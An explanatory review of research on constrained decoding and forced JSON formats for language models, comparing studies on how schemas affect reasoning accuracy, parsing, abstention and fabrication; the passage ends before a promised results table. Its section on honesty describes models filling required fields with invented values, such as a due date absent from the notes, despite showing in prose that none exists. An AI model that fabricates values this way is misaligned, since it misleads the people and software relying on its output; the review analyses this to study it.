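# Do Constrained Decoding and Forced Output Formats Change Model Reasoning and Honesty?

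## How a model is made to answer in a fixed format

A large language model is a program that continues text. Much of what these models write goes straight to other software, which needs an answer it can parse, such as a label, a letter from A to D, or a JSON object. JSON is a plain-text notation for named fields and their values, such as `{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}`. A single missing quotation mark makes the object unreadable to a program. Developers therefore ask for a fixed format in the prompt, and many also have the software that runs the model block any output that would break the format. This is called constrained decoding. Researchers disagree about whether requiring a fixed format makes the answers worse. A separate worry is that a model will fill in every field, even when it has no information to put there.

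### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and draws them from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them. At every step the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampler then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The new token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

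$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything written before step $t$. Ordinary decoding cannot take a token back, so once an answer opens with "Yes", every later token is conditioned on it, even if the explanation that follows would have pointed to "No".

### From a request to a guarantee

Developers have four main ways to make a model answer in a fixed format, and they differ in how much the format constrains the model while it generates its answer. The least restrictive is two-pass formatting. The model first answers in ordinary prose, without being told about a format, and a second call converts that prose into the required fields. This takes one more call than requesting the format directly.

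A format instruction is a request in the prompt, such as "reply in JSON with the fields `name` and `date`". Nothing enforces it, and models often fail to follow it. OpenAI's announcement of its schema-enforcing feature, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), reports that an older GPT-4 model matched complicated schemas less than 40% of the time. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained on such schemas matched them 93% of the time, and 100% with enforcement. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports valid output in 55.7% of cases without enforcement and 92.2% with it.

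JSON mode, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, guarantees that the output parses as JSON but not that it has particular fields. Both `{"value": 8}` and `{"legs": "eight"}` pass. Developers must still ask for JSON in the prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, the model may otherwise produce an endless run of spaces and line breaks, which JSON permits.

The strictest method is constrained decoding against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must have and the values each may take. Anthropic's guide *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. The booking code would fail if the model supplied the text `"two"` or `"2"`, as it might without enforcement. Enforcing the schema makes the model supply the number `2` instead.

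A schema can restrict an answer's content as well as its layout. For example, a closed-choice field accepts only values from a fixed list, such as four named types of spam. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes format constraints, which fix the structure, from validity constraints, which rule out answers of the wrong type or length, and reasoning constraints, which restrict how the model works through the problem. A result about one kind of constraint need not hold for the others.

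Commercial services tend to combine enforcement of a format with an instruction to follow it. When a developer turns on the feature that Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes, the service also adds an explanation of the expected format to the prompt. Comparing the feature with ordinary prose therefore measures the combined effect of the instruction and the enforcement. The output can still fail to match the schema. It may stop in the middle of an object if it reaches the length limit, and a refusal on safety grounds overrides the schema. Anthropic also advises developers to ignore capitalization when they check closed-choice values, because the model may capitalize a value differently from the list.

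### Masking a short JSON object

Constrained decoding works by masking, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. OpenAI illustrates this with a minimal schema, an object with one required field, `value`, that must hold a number. Suppose the prompt is "How many legs does a spider have?" The software that runs the model, called the engine, converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next, and tracks its place in that grammar as the text grows.

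| Output so far | Allowed next (examples) | Blocked (examples) | Token picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | `{` or `{"` | `A`, `8` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `value`, or a piece such as `val` | `{`, `legs` | `value` |
| `{"value` | `":` | `s`, `}` | `":` |
| `{"value":` | a digit, a minus sign | `"`, `null` | `8` |
| `{"value":8` | another digit, a decimal point, `}` | `legs` | `}` |

Some invented probabilities illustrate the rescaling. Suppose the model's first token is `A` (as in "A spider has...") with probability 0.60, `{` with 0.18, `{"` with 0.12, and some other token with 0.10. The grammar allows only `{` and `{"`, whose probabilities total 0.30. Dividing by 0.30 raises them to 0.60 and 0.40, and the sampler draws from those two. In the table it draws `{"`, after which the grammar no longer allows a second opening brace.

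Three steps later, the output is `{"value":` and the grammar requires a number. Suppose the model gives `8` a probability of 0.50, a quotation mark (the start of a string such as "eight") 0.30, `null` 0.10, `1` 0.05, and other forbidden tokens the remaining 0.05. The engine keeps only `8` and `1`, which total 0.55, and rescales them to about 0.91 and 0.09. Their ratio is still ten to one. After the closing brace, the engine lets the model end its output.

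In general, the probability of a token under the constraint is proportional to the model's own probability times 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it is not. With the scaling factor written out:

$$p_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[y_t \text{ allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

$Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens, which is 0.30 and 0.55 in the two steps above. The formula describes only one step. Repeating it can shift the odds between whole answers, an effect that can't be seen from a single step.

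A mask restricts some parts of an answer much more than others. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures the freedom it leaves by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step and adding up the results. Fixed text, such as a field name, contributes zero bits, and a choice between two single-token labels contributes one. Unrestricted prose contributes nearly 16 bits per token with a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, so the mask does almost nothing inside a free-text field.

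A format constraint does not check whether the content is true. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-2 for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth. Without a constraint, the model produced rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. When limited to a four-digit year beginning with 19, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

That paper also introduced a widely used way to make masking fast. Testing every token in the vocabulary against the rules at every step is slow. Willard and Louf instead turn the pattern into a finite-state machine, a diagram of states with arrows for each character that may come next. Before generation starts, they work out which tokens are legal from each state and store the results in an index. A lookup then takes about the same time however large the vocabulary is. In their example, the vocabulary has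 five strings, `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`, and the pattern is a decimal number. In the starting state, the index rules out only `A`. If the sampler picks `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so the next lookup returns only `42` and `1`.

The index has to be built over tokens because the rules apply to characters while models produce tokens, and the two do not match one to one (*SGLang*, 2023). Finite-state machines also cannot handle structures that nest to any depth, such as a menu inside a menu, so OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which can. The engine in *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens in advance into those that are always legal at a given point, those that never are, and a small remainder that it checks during generation. It can also let the model write prose freely until a certain tag appears, such as the name of a tool, and apply a grammar only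 from there.

Fixed formats matter in 2026 in large part because models use tools. Li and colleagues note that an AI agent, a model that acts through other programs, may have dozens or hundreds of tools to choose from in one request, and that each takes its inputs in its own structure. Google's *Structured outputs* recommends the feature for agents, for pulling names and dates out of text, and for sorting text into categories, with content moderation as a worked example. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) ranks the feature among the tools that developers use most and describes systems in which one agent's output is another's input. Anthropic offers structured outputs on seventeen Claude models.

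### Why the order and length of fields can matter

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. The computation for one token may not be enough to solve a problem with several steps, but a model that writes out the steps can use each intermediate result to produce the next. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408. If the format requires the answer first, the model has to produce 408 without writing out these steps beforehand.

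The order of fields can determine whether written reasoning helps. For the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, OpenAI suggests a schema that puts a list of reasoning steps before the answer. If the two fields are swapped, the model writes the steps after the answer, when they can justify it but not change it. OpenAI and Google produce fields in the order the schema lists them. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, so a developer who lists an optional reasoning field ahead of a required answer will still get the answer first.

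Across roughly 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, Lee and colleagues found the structured answer shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Their grammars for math problems included a reasoning field with no length limit, so the models could have written more there but did not. This differs somewhat from the risk described in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey which warns that constraints strong enough to block invalid actions can also block the deliberation behind correct ones. Some of the text missing from the structured answers may have been padding, so the shorter answers were not necessarily worse.

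Many current models also write hidden reasoning before the visible answer and outside the required format, so they may still reason when the schema has no reasoning field. Anthropic, for example, applies the grammar only to the final output. It warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and advises developers to request a short explanation instead.

Researchers usually measure a format's effect by subtracting a model's accuracy in the required format from its accuracy in free-form answers to the same questions. A model that gets 80% right in prose and 74% right in JSON loses six percentage points. Lee and colleagues call this difference the format tax.

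### Accuracy, fabrication, abstention and calibration

A format can change fabrication, abstention and calibration as well as accuracy. Another example schema from OpenAI is for extracting tasks from meeting notes, with a description, an owner and a due date for each. If the notes give a date and the model copies it correctly, that counts toward accuracy. If the notes give no date, writing one anyway is fabrication, because the model has given a concrete value for something the input gives no evidence about. Leaving the date out in that case is abstention. If the schema also includes a field for the model's confidence in each date, calibration is how closely those figures match how often the dates are right, so entries marked 90% should be correct nine times in ten.

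Forcing a model to choose an answer can seem to help if only accuracy is measured, because it can raise accuracy while also producing more wrong answers. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions, knows 60 of the answers, and has no idea about the other 40. If it can abstain on those 40, it scores 60. If it must pick a letter, it will guess about ten more correctly and score about 70, but it will also give about 30 wrong answers that it would otherwise not have given.

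Whether a model can abstain depends on the schema. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so developers let the model leave a field empty by permitting `null` as a value. This option, or another such as "insufficient evidence", must be in the schema before generation starts, because the mask removes anything the schema does not allow. The model can bypass the schema to refuse on safety grounds, but not to report a lack of evidence. OpenAI warns that input unrelated to the schema can lead to made-up values, and suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty fields in that case.

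In the narrow sense used here, an answer is honest if it matches what the same model shows it can tell when it answers in another format. Suppose a model, asked in prose, writes that the notes contain no due date, but enters March 14 when it has to complete a date field. The entry is dishonest because the prose answer shows that the model could tell the date was missing. If the model also gives March 14 in prose, it has made a mistake that the format didn't cause. Dishonesty in this sense doesn't require an intent to deceive. If the model puts most of its probability on `null` and the schema allows only a date, the mask alone is enough to produce the false entry.

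## The case that fixed formats damage reasoning

Some researchers think fixed formats make models reason worse, first because a format can leave out the written steps a model relies on or put them after the answer. Even a format with a field for reasoning may do harm, because the model must keep track of brackets, quotation marks and field names while it works on the problem. Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) suggest in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* that asking for JSON may also lead a model to draw on the wrong part of what it has learned, because models learned JSON mostly from computer code, while a task such as answering customers resembles different text.

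If this view is right, fixed formats should reduce accuracy more for weak models than for strong ones, and more on hard problems than on easy ones. The damage would also be easy to overlook, because software accepts a well-formed object whether or not the answer inside is right.

### The study that opened the dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Three of their tasks need several steps of reasoning. GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. In Last Letter, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, so "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". In Shuffled Objects, it works out the final state after a series of swaps. Four more tasks involve classification, such as picking one of 49 diagnoses for a patient or sorting financial text into categories.

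The study compares four levels of restriction, from loosest to strictest: ordinary prose, two-pass formatting, a format instruction, and JSON mode. The researchers also tested the format instruction with XML and YAML, two other notations for named fields. They kept the schemas small, with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. Because small changes in wording can affect a model's score, they averaged over nine prompts, combining three descriptions of each task with three of each format.

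They later ran the three reasoning tasks on GPT-4o mini, which could also enforce a full schema. These are its accuracy scores in percent:

| Task | Prose | Format instruction | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last Letter | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

On GSM8K, JSON mode scored 7.6 percentage points below prose and the enforced schema scored 2.9 below. On Last Letter, the enforced schema scored three points above prose. The enforced schema, the strictest method here, did better than JSON mode on every task, although Tam and colleagues conclude that stricter formats generally do more damage to reasoning. The smaller gaps are also hard to distinguish from the effect of prompt wording, because prose scores on GSM8K had a standard deviation of about four points across prompts, more than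 the loss from the enforced schema.

The older models' scores fell much more. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.6% of the GSM8K problems in prose, 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with the two fields, and 29.9% in JSON mode. The instruction did not lower Gemini 1.5 Flash's score, but JSON mode cut it from 89.3% to 47.8%. LLaMA 3 8B fell from 74.7% to 48.9% with the instruction, but only to 65.4% in JSON mode.

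Classification often improved in JSON mode. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right diagnosis 41.6% of the time in prose and 84.9% in JSON mode. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about five points on a task about stereotypes and three on financial text, although LLaMA 3 8B lost about five on the financial text. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by narrowing the possible answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because JSON mode doesn't restrict the answer to the 49 possible diagnoses. They also suggest that a label is harder to extract from a prose answer, which seems more likely to explain the gain. If so, some of the gain came from how the answers were scored, not from better judgment.

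The study remains contested, and Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, attacks the quality of its evaluations.

### Answers written before reasons

The clearest mechanism in the study is the order of the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% on Last Letter in prose and 1.8% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON response put the answer before the reason, so the model had to produce the whole string of letters without first writing out the last letter of each word.

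The prompts told the model to think step by step before answering, but JSON mode did not enforce that order. OpenAI's enforced schemas do, which may be why GPT-4o mini gained ten points on this task when the researchers switched it from JSON mode to a schema. Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B also scored only 0.7% and 7.6% on Last Letter in JSON mode.

A format with no place for reasoning can have the same effect. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested models on 100 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. GPT-4o solved 56.3% when it answered in prose, but only 17.0% when the prompt asked for a JSON object containing just the answer. Adding one reasoning field to the schema raised the score to 58.7%, so the loss came from the missing steps rather than the JSON.

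Claude Haiku 4.5, however, scored slightly better with the answer-only object (89.7%) than in prose. Fan asked for the format but did not enforce it, so a model could still write its working before the object, and Haiku may have done so. A stricter interface prevents this. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a tool call, its responses contained the tool's inputs and no working, and accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. CRANE, a decoding method from 2025, addresses this problem by extending a restrictive grammar with rules that permit reasoning.

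### How much of the loss was unreadable output

Tam and colleagues concluded that the gaps were not mainly caused by parsing errors, such as a missing quotation mark in an otherwise correct answer, which reflect a model's formatting rather than its reasoning. As evidence, they cite LLaMA 3 8B on Last Letter, where only 0.15% of the JSON outputs failed to parse. The model still scored 42 points lower on that task in JSON than in prose.

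Their GSM8K figures are less favorable to this conclusion. Scores rose when the researchers had Claude 3 Haiku repair unreadable outputs, so they had apparently counted those outputs as wrong. The last column of the table below roughly corrects for this by dividing each JSON score by the share of outputs that parsed, which assumes that the unreadable answers were right as often as the readable ones.

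| Model | Prose | JSON instruction | Failed to parse | Corrected JSON score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.13% | 49.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.75% | 63.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.07% | 58.6% |

The correction removes more than half of the gap for both Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B. If every unreadable answer had been right, each model would have come within about three points of its prose score, so parsing errors could explain most of their loss on this task. Parsing errors explain almost none of the loss for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dropped 27 points while producing nearly perfect JSON. Claude 3 Haiku also fell from 57.7% in prose to 31.6% in YAML on Last Letter without any parsing errors, though the YAML scores varied greatly with the wording of the prompt.

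Another of the study's tests suggests that the particular schema, rather than JSON notation, caused most of the loss in Claude 3 Haiku and even in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tam and colleagues removed the named fields from the prompt and asked only for a reply in JSON, which let the models choose their own fields and lay out their steps as they liked. GPT-3.5 Turbo then scored 74.7% on GSM8K, about a point below its prose score, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 87.0%, slightly above its prose score. LLaMA 3 8B recovered only part of its loss.

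### Later comparisons with prose

Fan provides the best evidence that a format can interfere with reasoning even when the model has a field to reason in. Fan's main JSON prompt is long and requires the model to give its understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, a solution with each step verified, and a final answer. A long prompt might lower accuracy by itself, so Fan wrote a control prompt that calls for the same content in ordinary prose. The difference in accuracy between the two prompts isolates the effect of the format.

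| Model | Short prose prompt | Matched prose prompt | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Most of Haiku's loss came from truncated responses. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens per response, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses were cut off at that limit. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its score rose to 84.0%, less than five points below its score with the short prose prompt. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped. Truncation therefore can't explain its 19-point loss against matched prose, and neither can parsing failures, because the JSON had none.

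Fan proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for limited capacity, and that only models with capacity to spare can do both. GPT-4o mini's results support this, since its score fell as the schema grew. It scored 59.0% in prose, 58.3% with one reasoning field, 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full set of nested fields. The simplest schema lowered the score by only 0.7 points, so these results are stronger evidence against elaborate schemas than against JSON. The larger schemas also came with longer prompts, and Fan acknowledges that the test does not separate the effects of the number of fields, the depth of nesting and the length of the instructions.

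The effect also depended on the subject. In single runs on graduate-level multiple-choice questions, JSON raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law, where the fields led it to consider the options one by one. It lowered the score by 13 points in physics, where each step of a solution has to build on the earlier ones. Fan found no significant effect on GSM8K, which was easy for all the models. Similarly, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) reports no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios with GPT-4o.

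It is less clear whether the strongest models are immune. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON, a difference that could be chance. Sonnet scored 93% with the full schema, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Its other scores stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model and keeps the original figure. If that explanation is wrong, Sonnet is not immune either.

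Unlike these tests, those in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) used masking, with the method that Willard and Louf introduced. Schall and de Melo compared prose with enforced JSON on 11 open-weight models of four to eight billion parameters. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. They conclude that constraints often help base models and often harm instruction-tuned ones on tasks where the model has to write an answer.

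The second half of that conclusion holds up well on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage. All six instruction-tuned models did worse in JSON, by 2.4 to 11.3 points. In one passage about steam engines, engineers provided "lap" by lengthening the rubbing surfaces of a valve. Asked how lap is provided, a Llama model gave the right phrase in prose. In JSON, it copied a later part of the same sentence, which describes the effect rather than the method.

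The first half has less support. Only two of the five base models improved on SQuAD: Llama 3 8B rose from 42.5% to 59.6% and Mistral 7B from 64.7% to 71.5%. OLMo 7B fell from 72.0% to 38.0%. The scoring may exaggerate such losses, because an answer counts as right if the correct phrase appears anywhere in it. A prose answer that copies a long stretch of the passage is more likely to include the phrase. This may also be why OLMo's base model scored higher in prose than its instruction-tuned version (72.0% against 59.4%). A limit of 64 tokens per answer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

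The pattern changes on other tasks. When the models wrote short biographies, five of the six instruction-tuned ones got a larger share of their facts right in JSON. Most of them also stated far fewer facts. Llama 3 8B dropped from about 103 per response to 45, and may have left out those it was less likely to get right. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, most models' scores changed little, though the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Phi-3 each lost 12 or 13 points.

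Schall and de Melo also looked for a cause by taking questions that a model had answered correctly in prose but wrongly in JSON, and comparing the probability it gave to the first token of each answer. The probability was lower in JSON, which they interpret as a sign that the constraint blocks the model's most likely wording. But they selected cases in which the JSON answer was wrong, so a lower probability is not surprising, and the comparison can't establish that the constraint caused the mistake.

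One of their results does not fit well with the idea that formats hurt reasoning by removing written steps. When they added a `thinking` field before the answer on SQuAD, all 11 models did worse, and Mistral's instruction-tuned model fell from 73.7% to 37.3%. Finding a phrase in a passage takes few intermediate steps, so the field could not help much. If the 64-token limit still applied, some models may also have run out of tokens before they reached the answer.

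### Requested JSON against enforced JSON

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) makes a narrower comparison, between enforcing a format with software and only requesting it in the prompt. Both conditions use JSON, so the comparison cannot show how either would perform against prose. The main experiment covers three models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model answered 1,000 generated problems in five ways, for 15,000 responses in all. The problems include short arithmetic, simple logic and keeping track of who holds an object.

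Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Without enforcement, a program that accepts only valid JSON would receive about 12 right answers and 50 wrong ones from 100 requests, and reject the other 38. With enforcement, it would receive 11 right answers and 89 wrong ones. The number of right answers it receives hardly changes, but failures it could have caught and retried become wrong answers that it accepts.

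Without enforcement, the models got 32.2% of the arithmetic problems right, but only 3.3% were both right and in valid JSON. Nearly all of the correct answers came in outputs that broke the format. Enforcing the schema ruled out those outputs, and accuracy fell to 5.3%. The schema had room only for an answer, so this may be another case where the models did worse because they couldn't write out their steps.

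The two Qwen2.5 models lost 11.9 and 20.0 points, but SmolLM2 improved because it was poor at producing JSON without help. Ray also tested a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

In another of Ray's experiments, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters filled in the details of a calendar event from a one-sentence request. The share of correct events fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Parsing errors don't explain the drop, because the model produced valid JSON every time in both conditions. In one case, the model entered 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting with Leo but got everything else right, so a calendar program would have booked the wrong length.

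This is a large loss, but it doesn't look like a general failure of reasoning. All 104 incorrect events under enforcement had the wrong duration, and only two had any other mistake. The request stated the duration, so the model only had to copy it. A fault this specific may come from how the model and the decoding software together produce that number. In a separate test, Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different engine enforced the same schema.

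*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that take customers' orders, and finds no such loss. Enforcement changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +4.3 points across four models, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude any loss of more than five points. Three of the four are much larger than the models in Ray's main experiment. The fourth, Gemma 2 2B, is similar in size, but it got no orders right without enforcement, so its accuracy could not fall.

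### One format against another

Some of the largest differences occur in tool use. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, replaced the usual structured tool call with a plain-language list in which the model writes YES or NO next to each tool's name. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, the share of trials in which the model chose exactly the right tools rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. When Somma and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 models, the share was 47.4% with structured calls and 62.3% with the list.

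Neither study compares a format with free prose, because the list is also a fixed format that a program has to parse. The list prompt also tells the model to think first and then makes it decide on every tool in turn, while the structured prompt does not. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than the change in notation.

The replication has further problems. Two models produced 627 of its 755 errors with structured calls, and one of them, Mistral 7B, has no built-in support for such calls. Somma and colleagues scored a model as 0% wherever nearly all its trials ended in errors. Without this adjustment, structured calls averaged 51.9%. GPT-5 did about equally well with either format. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 12 points from the list in the original study but lost 34 in the replication, which had incomplete data for that model. This reversal suggests the results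 depend heavily on how each team set up its test.

The choice of notation can matter a great deal, even among machine-readable formats. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues had 13 open-weight models extract information, such as names or the details of a spoken request, and write it as JSON, XML or simple key-value pairs. The choice changed the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items the model found, by 2 to 46 points. This comparison has no prose condition either, so it cannot show that structure does harm. But it does mean that an effect measured with only one notation may come from that notation rather than from structure in general. In tests by Tam and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 49.3% on GSM8K in JSON and 45.1% in XML, but 73.9% in YAML, less than three points below its score in prose.

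## The case that constraints do no harm in a fair comparison

People who argue that constraints do no harm start from the premise that a program would have rejected any answer containing a token the mask blocks. They conclude that masking can fix an answer that would have failed to parse but should not harm one that would have parsed anyway. When a study finds worse results with constraints, they suspect that the constrained and unconstrained runs used different prompts or that the scoring favored one of them.

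Will Kurt made this case in November 2024 on behalf of .txt, a company that sells constrained decoding. Kurt describes the method as running a parser in reverse, because any pattern a program can use to read an answer, JSON or otherwise, can also constrain the answer as the model writes it. A fair test then gives the model the same prompt in both conditions and changes only whether software enforces the pattern.

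### A prompt that never mentioned JSON

Kurt first challenged the 7.6% score that Tam and colleagues reported for Llama 3 8B on Last Letter in JSON mode. In their released data, Kurt found a prompt for that task and model with a closely matching score. The prompt explained the task, asked the model to think step by step, then added only "You must use the tool". It did not mention JSON, name the fields or describe any tool. Kurt argues that a well-informed person could not have worked out from this prompt what to write.

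Kurt's replacement prompt asks for a JSON object with a reasoning field followed by an answer field, and includes a solved example in that form. With this prompt, the same model scored 73% without enforcement and 77% with it, so the 7.6% score came from a poor setup rather than from JSON itself.

However, the objection does not apply to all of the study's losses. GPT-3.5 Turbo still lost 27 points on GSM8K with another prompt that did ask for JSON and name the two fields.

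### One set of answers, three scores

The second objection concerns Tam and colleagues' use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each response. Kurt rescored Llama's recorded prose responses to one Last Letter prompt in two other ways.

| How the answer was extracted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strict pattern ("answer is" and four letters) | 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% |
| Several more flexible patterns | 61% |

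The strict pattern missed answers such as "AAA R" and "e-S-S-E", which Kurt counts as correct. Scoring alone accounts for the 26-point spread, which is larger than many of the disputed format effects.

This does not explain why JSON did worse than prose in the original study. Claude gave the prose answers slightly less credit than the flexible patterns did, so more generous scoring would have widened the gap. The flexible patterns did have an advantage, because Kurt wrote them after seeing what the strict one missed. The objection is more damaging to studies whose results favor enforcement, since almost any enforced format will look better than prose if prose scores 35% because of a strict parser.

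### Kurt's own results

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt concludes that constrained decoding clearly does not hurt performance. The evidence is thin for such a firm conclusion, because it comes from one model and the differences are small. The four-point gain on Last Letter, for example, amounts to about six of the 150 test questions.

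The table's "unstructured" score of 73% for Last Letter comes from a prompt that asked for JSON without enforcing it, so the table is not a comparison with prose. In prose, the model scored 65% or 66%, depending on the parser, and 68% when Kurt enforced a pattern on the prose. Enforcement added two to four points in either format. JSON beat prose by a wider margin, but that comparison is unfair by Kurt's own standard because the two prompts describe the task differently.

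Kurt had also improved the prose prompt. Its solved example originally had two names, although every question had four. With a four-name example, the score under the strict pattern was 65%, up from 35% on the recorded responses. The higher score came from a new run of the model, so the example may not account for the whole change, but it probably made more difference than enforcement did.

An earlier .txt post, *Structured Generation Improves LLM performance*, covers more models. All eight scored higher on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems when software enforced a pattern on their answers. Without enforcement, one of them, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for math, fell from 63.4% to 18.9% when the solved examples in the prompt changed from plain questions and answers to JSON. Masking therefore could not have caused the drop. With enforcement, the model scored 71.1% on the JSON prompt and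 73.8% on the plain one, which suggests that it could still solve the problems but had been writing answers the parser could not read.

The gains in that test depended on how much reasoning the pattern allowed. The limit was 700 characters, and when it was cut to 300 or 500, the improvement shrank and in some cases disappeared. A schema can therefore lower accuracy through a length limit even if its brackets and field names do no harm.

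Not everyone who repeated the tests agreed with Kurt. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo (2024) benchmarked commercial models and found that structured outputs lowered GPT-4o mini's performance on some tasks. The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

### Four engines, one prompt

In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran the same three tasks on Llama 3.1 8B with four decoding engines. Every run used a JSON prompt based on Kurt's, so the table isolates the effect of enforcing JSON from the effect of asking for it.

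| Engine | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 52.6% | 80.1% |
| XGrammar | 51.2% | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| llama.cpp | 52.0% | 52.6% | 82.4% |
| Outlines | 53.3% | 53.0% | 81.6% |
| Guidance | 54.0% | 55.9% | 83.8% |

No engine lowered the score on any task, and the largest gain was 3.7 points. Part of that gain may come from the schemas' requirements for the answer, such as a valid number on GSM8K. These researchers also have an interest in the outcome, since the project behind Guidance, the best-scoring engine, hosts the benchmark.

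Four engines enforcing the same rules on the same model differed by two to three points on each task, so the choice of engine mattered about as much as the decision to use one. On GSM8K, each engine also solved some problems that all the others got wrong. If masking only deleted illegal tokens, the engines should have produced nearly the same answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that Guidance scores highest because of token healing, which lets the model reconsider the token where supplied text meets generated text.

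Engines can also enforce a schema incorrectly. Most schemas are written in a language called JSON Schema, whose official test suite covers 45 categories of features. Geng and colleagues found that llama.cpp blocked valid output in 18 of those categories, Outlines in 16, Guidance in seven and XGrammar in five. The mask then removes answers that a program would have accepted, which contradicts the argument's main premise. The three reasoning tasks are unlikely to reveal this problem because their schemas are very simple.

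Even a correct mask could cause a mistake. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write 89,000 in a field that accepts only digits. The mask blocks the comma after 89, and the model, which would not normally write the number without one, produces 890000.

### Separating the format from hints about the answer

Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest test with matched prompts. Ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters solved the problems, and an eleventh only extracted answers in the two-pass runs. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning. They also offer a proof that, under certain conditions, masking cannot make a correct final answer less likely.

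They added the three kinds of constraint one at a time. The format constraint accepted any text as the answer. The validity constraint restricted the answer itself, for example to exactly four letters for Last Letter or a whole number from 0 to 999 for AIME. The reasoning constraint forced the response to begin with "Let's think step by step".

The models also answered in different ways. In one, they reasoned inside a field of the JSON object. In another, they reasoned in ordinary prose and then wrote a JSON object containing only the answer, and the mask applied only to that object. These are the Last Letter scores, in percent, for six of the ten models:

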